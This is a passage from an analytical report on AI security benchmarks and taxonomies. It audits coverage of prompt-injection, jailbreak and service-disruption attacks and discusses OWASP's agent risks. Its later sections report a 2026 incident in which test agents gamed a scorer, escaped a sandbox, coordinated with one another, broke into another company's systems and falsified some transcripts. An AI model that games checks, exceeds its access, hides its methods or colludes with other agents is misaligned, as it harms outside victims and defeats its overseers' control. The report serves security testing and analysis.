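An expert who checked 200 of Gemini's classifications judged 92% of them correct. A second expert, who insisted on the most specific leaf available, accepted only 72%. In further checks, two experts independently classified 115 attacks, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, redid 200 of Gemini's classifications.

| Comparison | Same leaf | Same cell | Same row |
|---|---|---|---|
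| Two experts, 115 attacks | 70.4% | 86.1% | not given |
| Gemini and Claude, 200 attacks | 63.0% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

The totals for whole rows are therefore much more reliable than the counts for single leaves. Agreement was also weaker in the less-studied areas, where the experts chose different cells for 6 of 15 information disclosure attacks and 4 of 15 service disruption attacks.

To see what Gemini had missed, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to count. Gemini had listed 76 of them (89%) and invented none. The nine it missed were all lesser-known, so the tree may undercount rare attacks.

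The database is a bigger concern, because Promptfoo doesn't publish its rules for including papers. When Iyer and colleagues compared it with the references of an independent survey, it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers within its scope. They report that the techniques from the missing 18 are still in the tree, because other papers describe them. If the database favours popular topics, it would hold too few papers on the others and make them look more neglected than they are. Iyer and colleagues mistakenly argue the opposite, that the neglected topics would be even more neglected than their counts suggest.

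None of this affects which cells a benchmark reaches, because the researchers determined that from each benchmark's documentation. However, they don't report a second, independent mapping.

### What the three main benchmarks test

The audit concentrates on one benchmark for harmful text and two for agents. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. It has 510 harmful behaviours, including 110 that involve an image and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. An attack succeeds if the model produces the forbidden content. The benchmark fixes answers at 512 tokens, because a different length could change the measured success rate by up to 30%. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still describes HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training. But HarmBench tests refusals, so it wouldn't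 show whether the mail assistant obeys a stranger's message.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) does test this kind of obedience. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. The planted instruction harms the user directly in 510 of them, for example by moving money, and steals data in the other 544. An agent built on GPT-4 obeyed the planted instruction in 24% of valid cases, and in 47% when a stock phrase reinforced it.

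Zhan and colleagues report results separately for the two steps of data theft, retrieving the data and sending it. Without the stock phrase, the GPT-4 agent retrieved the private data in about 33% of cases. After retrieving it, the agent sent the data to the attacker 98% of the time. If the furniture company's assistant behaves similarly, the company can't count on it to withhold data it has retrieved. However, InjecAgent's tools are simulated, and every case begins after the agent has fetched the planted text.

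*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a working system. It simulates four settings, including a bank and an office with email, and pairs 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 cases. A program checks the result, for example whether a message was sent. The standard attack addresses the model by name and claims to come from the user. That is spoofing in the ordinary STRIDE sense, so the audit's reason for leaving spoofing out is doubtful, at least for techniques.

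In the most effective defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried, the agent chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside content. With it, attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded only 7.5% of the time. The defence fails when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, as in 17% of cases. The mail assistant has the same weakness, because its job requires the tools that the thief used.

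### Three coverage figures

The table combines the audit's count of leaves with its map of the three benchmarks. H stands for HarmBench, I for InjecAgent and A for AgentDojo. "Partly" means a benchmark includes one to four methods for that cell but does not focus on it.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-Modal | Indirect Injection | Model Internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
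| Safety and Alignment Bypass | 78 (H, partly) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H, partly) | 0 | 13 |
| System and Tool Hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Information Exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service Disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The top row has 377 of the 507 leaves, or 74.4%. The benchmarks reach at most six cells, none in the bottom row or the last column. Adding AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT fills no more cells. Coverage can be calculated from this table in three ways.

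| What is counted | Coverage | Without the partly covered cells | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 6 of 24 (25%) | 4 of 24 (17%) | How many combinations of target and technique does a benchmark reach? |
| Cells with leaves | 5 of 19 (26%) | 3 of 19 (16%) | How many combinations with catalogued attacks does a benchmark reach? |
| Leaves in covered cells | 409 of 507 (81%) | 278 of 507 (55%) | How much of the catalogued variety lies in an area that a benchmark reaches? |

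Iyer and colleagues prefer the count of all cells. They argue that the leaves mostly reflect where research has concentrated, and that another jailbreak test doesn't help a company facing runaway costs. This is a good reason not to rely on the 81%. But giving every cell the same weight is also arbitrary, because obfuscation for service disruption, with one leaf, counts as much as obfuscation for safety bypass, with 125. Counting only rows gives coverage of three out of four targets (75%), and counting only columns gives five out of six techniques (83%). Service disruption and model internals have no coverage under any of these counts.

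The 81% is also not the share of leaves tested. The audit assigns 20 HarmBench methods to the top row, two more than HarmBench's own total of 18. The four cells they fall in have 364 leaves. Even if each method tested a different leaf, HarmBench would test only 20 of them, or about 5%.

The count of cells, like a count of OWASP categories, does not measure how thoroughly a benchmark tests each cell. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo now offers more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used AgentDojo to compare 13 models from six providers. The extra combinations and models would not change the 25% figure.

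As with ATLAS, the furniture company needs to measure coverage against only the attacks it could face. A stranger who can only send mail to the assistant is limited to indirect injection, and the benchmarks cover two of the four cells in that column. They don't test whether a planted message could make the assistant write something abusive to a customer or start an expensive task that never ends. If the company rents a closed model, it has less reason to worry about the model internals column, since many of those attacks require access to the model's weights or internal calculations.

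### Where the audit contradicts itself

InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover exactly the same two cells. This conflicts with the claim in the audit's abstract that the three main benchmarks cover cells that do not overlap, and with a later claim that no benchmark cross-validates another's area. "Zero overlap" is true only between HarmBench and the other two. When the remaining three benchmarks are included, four of the six covered cells are each covered by at least two benchmarks.

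Data theft by indirect injection, one of the cells that InjecAgent and AgentDojo share, has no leaves. Iyer and colleagues call this a gap in the literature, although all 544 of InjecAgent's data-stealing cases belong in that cell. The mismatch seems to come from sorting leaves and benchmarks differently. They gave each leaf a single cell and put most leaves for planted instructions under hijacking, because the agent takes an action. They sorted the agent benchmarks by the attacker's goal, which put the thefts under exfiltration.

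Sorting both by action would lower coverage to 5 of 24 cells (21%). Sorting both by goal would put leaves in the empty cell and raise coverage of the cells with leaves to 6 of 20 (30%). The furniture company's theft would also change rows. Another empty cell, service disruption through images or sound, is also misleading. According to the audit's appendix, the papers do contain such attacks, but they were filed in neighbouring cells.

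According to the audit, there is also no benchmark that covers the growing categories of hijacking and exfiltration, but its own map shows two that do. The growth is plausible, since the share of distinct attacks aimed at hijacking rose from 5% to 16% between late 2023 and early 2026, while the share aimed at safety bypass fell from 92% to 74%.

Iyer and colleagues also mistakenly claim that service disruption has the highest rate of new attacks, at 34.3% of mentions, and recommend that new benchmarks start there. Their table gives higher rates for information disclosure (39.6%) and for manipulating how a model generates text (41.5%). If new attacks are counted as a share of distinct attacks instead of mentions, service disruption has the lowest rate, about 45%, though there are better reasons to test it.

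### Does anything test service disruption?

The strongest reason is cost. Iyer and colleagues cite an attack that made models use up to 46 times as many tokens for reasoning while their answers stayed correct. Suppose an ordinary message costs the furniture company 2 cents to process. If the cost also rose 46-fold, 10,000 hostile messages would cost $9,200 instead of $200. A test that looked only for harmful text would pass every answer. Another attack cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute, so a simple limit on the number of requests might not stop it.

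A benchmark for such attacks has to record tokens, delay and money. *SoK* (2026) compares 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks and finds that 20 of them measure only the attack success rate. It proposes also measuring how many requests the service can handle under attack and whether its answers are still correct, and stating the attacker's budget.

AgentDojo already includes one of these measures. Debenedetti and colleagues report how often an agent still completes the user's task correctly during an attack, which they interpret as a form of robustness to denial of service. Most of the models they tested scored 10 to 25 percentage points lower under attack. The audit's claim that none of its six benchmarks measures whether answers remain correct is therefore wrong. However, AgentDojo's attackers have other goals, so any disruption is a side effect.

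A benchmark devoted to the problem had also appeared five months before the audit. In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two automated attackers that try to make a model produce far too much text. They measured output length relative to the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Under the stronger attacker, Phi-3, a small open model, produced output averaging 2.7 times its window. In 46% of trials, it was still generating text when it reached the test's limit.

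The audit cites BenchOverflow, a 2026 paper on measuring excessive output, as evidence that such attacks work, but does not include it among the benchmarks. The claim that "nothing tests service disruption" is therefore true only of the six benchmarks in the audit, and only if AgentDojo's side measure is set aside. Adding the benchmark by Manu and colleagues would raise coverage to 7 of 24 cells, or 29%.

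An attack that causes endless output is hard to place in a particular cell of the bottom row, because the columns are based on defences such as safety training and input filters. The obvious defence against this attack is a spending limit, which has no column. This may be one reason the experts disagreed so often about service disruption.

Researchers have begun to reuse these tests. *SHIELD* (2026), a proposed defence against resource exhaustion, draws on four sets of attacks, two of them from Manu and colleagues. All four work by making a model write too much, but an agent can also waste money in other ways. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes an attack that leads an agent into long chains of tool calls, while the user's task usually still succeeds. At the furniture company, the clerk would get a correct answer, and only the bill would show the problem.

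Different forms of exhaustion also need different defences. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tested a defence for agents on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The defence cut token consumption by 74% (from about 720,000 to 186,000) when a tool returned an enormous result, but by only about 14% (from 221,000 to 189,000) when the attack enlarged the context that the agent carried from step to step.

### Newer benchmarks and the empty cells

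Most of the newer benchmarks fall in the row that HarmBench already covers. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* defines jailbreaks as deliberate efforts by users to get past safety guardrails, which places the benchmark under safety bypass. The benchmark tests text alone and text combined with images, so it might complete HarmBench's partial coverage of the cross-modal cell, but it adds no new cell.

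The Resilience Gap is a useful addition. It measures the difference between a system's safety score in normal use and its score under attack. MLCommons tested 39 models, and none scored as well under attack as in normal use. In the text results, MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives three systems the grade "Very Good" and none the top grade, "Excellent". The systems are anonymous, so the furniture company can't use the results to choose a model.

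MLCommons says that version 0.5 covers only single-turn conversations in English, and that its automatic judge makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but in June it still listed version 0.5 as a draft. A separate group is working on a standard for the reliability of agents, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

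The research organisation FAR.AI launched another benchmark in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost is more informative than a success rate alone, but the leaderboard is another test of safety bypass.

*MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) is the broadest of the newer test sets. It runs 40 attack methods, five from each of eight categories, against five open models. The equal numbers keep jailbreaks from dominating the totals. One category covers poisoned document stores or memories and another covers backdoors planted in the model, so the set includes training-phase attacks that the audit excludes. Success rates ranged from 18% of valid attempts on GPT-OSS-20B to 49% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek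 model.

MechAudit-40 does not fill the Model Internals column. Its detector looks for signs of an attack in a model's internal calculations, but the benchmark does not test attacks that manipulate those calculations. Guo and colleagues also exclude attacks on availability, closed models, and attacks that use images or sound.

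## Agents, and failures with no outside attacker

The benchmarks in the audit are all built on the assumption that somebody wants a model to misbehave, but an agent can also do damage when nobody wants it to. OWASP's list for agents has an entry for this. A difficult case for that entry came in July 2026, when several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

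### The ten agent risks

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December, about eight months before the current LLM list. The table condenses the short descriptions that introduce each risk in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

| Entry | What it names | Incident named at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions turn the agent to someone else's purpose | EchoLeak |
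| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope | – |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent connects to while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Instructions in ordinary language lead the agent to run code | AutoGPT |
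| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted material in memory changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | – |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and does more damage as it goes | – |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation misleads a person into approving a harmful action | – |
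| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts on its own account, against its purpose, and may conceal it | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of the ten. Their expert reviewers included Vassilev of NIST and Bargury of Zenity, the company that worked with MITRE on its first group of agent techniques. Any agreement between the agent list and NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS is therefore not fully independent.

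Most of the entries begin with someone deceiving the agent or tampering with something it uses, but Rogue Agents can begin without either. *OWASP ASI10*, from the glossary of the security vendor PointGuard AI, explains that the entry concerns how an agent acts once its behaviour has diverged, whatever the cause. Its examples include collusion and scheming, in which an agent appears compliant while pursuing a hidden objective.

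On that reading, even the theft from the furniture company might qualify, because the assistant gave the clerk an accurate summary while it sent the records away. But almost any successful injection would then create a rogue agent, and the entry would add little to what Agent Goal Hijack already covers. The entry is more useful for cases where no outsider's instructions explain what the agent did.

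### When a risk changes lists

According to Help Net Security, the leaders of the LLM list say a risk belongs on the agent list once the model "becomes an actor", meaning that it can use tools, remembers earlier sessions and takes actions that have further effects.

It is unclear whether the mail assistant counts as an actor. It has tools, and its actions have consequences, but its job doesn't require memory between sessions. If an actor needs all three, the assistant stays on the LLM list until the company lets it remember customers' preferences, and then the same theft would be classified on the other list. If one of the three is enough, nearly every useful application is an actor. Requiring the clerk to approve each outgoing message would not settle the question, because the assistant would still look up records without asking.

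Taken literally, the rule would also leave nothing in the LLM list's entry for Excessive Agency. Invicti reports that this entry now refers readers to the agent list when the model is itself an actor, so the leaders evidently expect people to use both lists. EchoLeak, OWASP's example for Agent Goal Hijack, is just as hard to assign to one list, because Copilot leaked data by putting an image address in an answer, which requires no tool for sending data.

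The rule works better as advice to read the second list than as a way of sorting risks, because the same attack can be counted under both lists. The email used to rob the furniture company already falls under three LLM entries, and it also fits Agent Goal Hijack and Tool Misuse. A company that combined the lists could claim to have covered five of 20 entries with that one email.

### What happened in July 2026

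Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment intended to isolate it from the internet and from other agents.

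Agents escaped the sandbox, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve datasets, gained administrator-level control of a group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

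Those 700 are 58% of the agents that used the message board. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% joined the attack. Neither percentage measures how likely an agent would be to attack given the opportunity, because most agents never found the board and many had no reason to look for it.

The agents that did look had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI had unintentionally asked them to exploit a flaw in a way that could not work, and they searched for another way to get a passing score. The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

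According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce the answers within hours. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and hundreds of agents attacked another company to get past that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented it.

The investigators based their account of the agents' motives on the agents' written reasoning, which is better evidence than their actions alone. But there was far too much of it for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

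### Four schemes, one incident

OpenAI calls the incident "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario", which is close to the agent list's description of Rogue Agents. The table's placements are based on the published definitions, not on rulings by the bodies that maintain them.

| Scheme | Closest categories | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP agent list | Rogue Agents, with Identity & Privilege Abuse and Tool Misuse | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication is about forged messages, and these agents mostly sent genuine ones |
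| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques for single steps, such as Valid Accounts and Command and Scripting Interpreter | A technique belongs to an adversary, and OpenAI intended no attack |
| NIST taxonomy | Possibly Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) | No outside attacker started it, and the agents broke into ordinary software |
| STRIDE matrix of Iyer and colleagues | The rows for hijacking and exfiltration | No column covers escape from a sandbox |

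NIST's category of indirect injection may fit, because OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes. An agent read text left by another agent and then did something its developer did not want. That matches the usual definition of prompt injection, which doesn't require the text's writer to be an outsider or even a person. However, many of the agents that read the messages were already looking for a way to cheat, so the messages may have given them a method more than a new goal.

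The STRIDE matrix has a different problem. Iyer and colleagues left out repudiation, which in the ordinary sense includes falsifying the records of one's own actions. In this incident, agents studied how to falsify such records, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

The original six-letter checklist covers the incident better than the matrix does. Agents forged credentials (spoofing), replaced a trusted item in a software store (tampering), read private data and gained administrator rights. A week before the attack, heavy agent activity had also taken an internal service offline (denial of service). But matching every event to a category doesn't explain why the incident happened.

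Recording the case in ATLAS would mean choosing a maturity label, and "Realized" requires a real adversary. OpenAI was running an exercise, but Hugging Face had a real incident, and whether the agents count as a real adversary depends on how one understands their role.

### Adversary, weakness or misconduct

The agents were an adversary to Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and that it reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, but this came too late to help his staff contain the break-in. OpenAI compares the agents' conduct to coordinated attacks by conventional intruders.

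The incident also appears to reflect a weakness in how OpenAI ran its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on, and OpenAI's chronology supports this. In May, agents were leaving notes for one another, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen the notes and forbidden internet access. After an alarm on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

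CWE could describe the credentials that many test runs shared and the flaws in the service they used. But no coding weakness explains a decision to let a test continue after an alarm. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

On the remaining reading, the fault lies in the models' conduct. OpenAI attributes the incident to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as its designers meant. Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even if the agent meant no harm, the later investigation makes the suggestion about cheating hard to accept. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, and others that tried to hide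 how they had obtained an answer.

These readings are compatible, but they call for different tests.

| Reading | What to test | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were an adversary | Whether the victim's systems withstand persistent, coordinated intruders | Any company with systems on the internet |
| OpenAI's set-up was weak | Whether the sandbox refuses forbidden requests that a tester sends to it directly | Whoever runs the agents |
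| The models misbehaved | What agents do when they can't complete their task honestly | The model's developer, and in part its customers |

None of these tests needs a prompt from a collection of attacks. OpenAI has since built one of the third kind, which measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. This is encouraging for customers, but the remaining risk also depends on the original rate. If 5% of unprotected runs did damage, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.05%, or one run in 2,000.

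The furniture company can try a modest version. Without attacking the assistant, the tester asks about an order whose record is missing and watches what happens. The assistant might say that it cannot answer, invent a delivery date, or start searching other customers' files.

### Do such events belong in an attack taxonomy?

One argument for including these failures is that the victim has to respond as it would to a human break-in. Hugging Face had to find the intruder, close the entry points and replace stolen credentials. It also had to describe the attack before it knew who or what the attacker was. If a taxonomy covers only events with a hostile person behind them, nobody can classify an incident until they know the attacker's motives, which they may never learn.

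A defender of the narrower scope can reply that existing catalogues cover the victim's side of the incident. An analyst can record a stolen credential in ATT&CK without deciding who used it or why. This incident differs in its cause, and listing that cause as an attack could mislead testers into looking for hostile inputs when the trigger was an honest mistake in the task.

One argument for leaving such events to safety evaluation is that investigators need training records and repeated experiments on the model to answer their questions. The Decoder lists several of these questions from METR, including whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have behaved worse under other circumstances. Vassilev and colleagues left non-adversarial failures out of NIST's taxonomy for a similar reason, since it classifies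 attacks by the attacker's goals and these failures have no attacker.

The counterargument is that separating security from safety can cause teams to miss a failure. OpenAI's responders treated the early signs as security events and repaired the service. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Someone thinking about both security and safety might have asked why the agents were exchanging messages. Most companies that use agents also have no safety evaluators. If OWASP removed Rogue Agents from its list, the furniture company would probably never test for that risk.

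The second pair of arguments shows that specialists are needed to study the causes, but doesn't show that the event needs a separate record. An incident database could list the steps of an attack as techniques and record its origin in another field, with values such as "outside attacker", "operator's own agent" and "unknown". Hugging Face could have entered "unknown" on 16 July and updated it on 21 July. NIST could keep its narrower scope, and OWASP could keep an entry that prompts ordinary companies to look for such failures.

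### What a single prompt can't show

A tester who sent one prompt and read one answer would have learned little about the agents in this incident, which first used the main message board on 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing single messages and longer exchanges separately, because a restriction that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth or later.

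Even a small risk adds up over many steps. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of taking a harmful action at each step, the chance that it takes at least one in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or roughly 40%. Real steps are not independent, and an agent that has failed repeatedly may become more willing to try something forbidden. The guide therefore also suggests testing with broken tools and half-completed tasks, which is the closest its advice comes to the impossible tasks that set off the July attack.

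Long runs can also hide damage from a tester who checks only the final answer. *Beyond Max Tokens* showed that chains of tool calls can raise costs while usually still completing the task. In the July incident, the record itself was in doubt. The guide's advice to check whether an agent can suppress or alter its logs looks reasonable given that 7% of transcripts contained falsified entries.

Testers usually reset an application between prompts so that one result does not influence the next, and the usual error bounds depend on this. But a reset also deletes anything an attacker has planted in the application's stored memory. To test for memory poisoning, the tester has to leave a harmless marker in one session and look for its effects in another, perhaps days later. If the mail assistant keeps notes on regular customers, for example, a false note that one of them has authorised a new delivery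 address would do nothing until that customer's next order.

Resetting the model may not be enough. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. That model needed no memory of the attack because the surrounding software had kept the material. A tester who checks only the assistant's memory will miss anything one run has left for the next in files, tickets or shared folders.

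Messages between agents are harder still to test one prompt at a time. InjecAgent and AgentDojo each examine how a single agent handles hostile content. Wijk and colleagues measured what happened when many agents could influence one another. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the message board and sent over a thousand messages. One agent became a coordinator and, by the investigators' estimate, issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, so 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

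Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the rest of the group. A test of a single agent would miss this behaviour because there would be no other agents to help. These figures come from one unusual event, with safeguards off and many broken tasks. They show that agents can organise themselves in this way, but they don't measure how often agents in ordinary businesses will do so.

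Two connected agents can fail together even if each passes every test on its own. Suppose the furniture company connects its mail assistant to a second agent that books deliveries. A stranger's message contains a planted instruction. The mail assistant takes no harmful action but repeats the instruction in a summary, which the delivery agent trusts because it came from the mail assistant. Checking the sender's identity would not help, because the summary is not forged. To find the fault, the company would have to send a message to the mail assistant and check which deliveries the delivery agent books.
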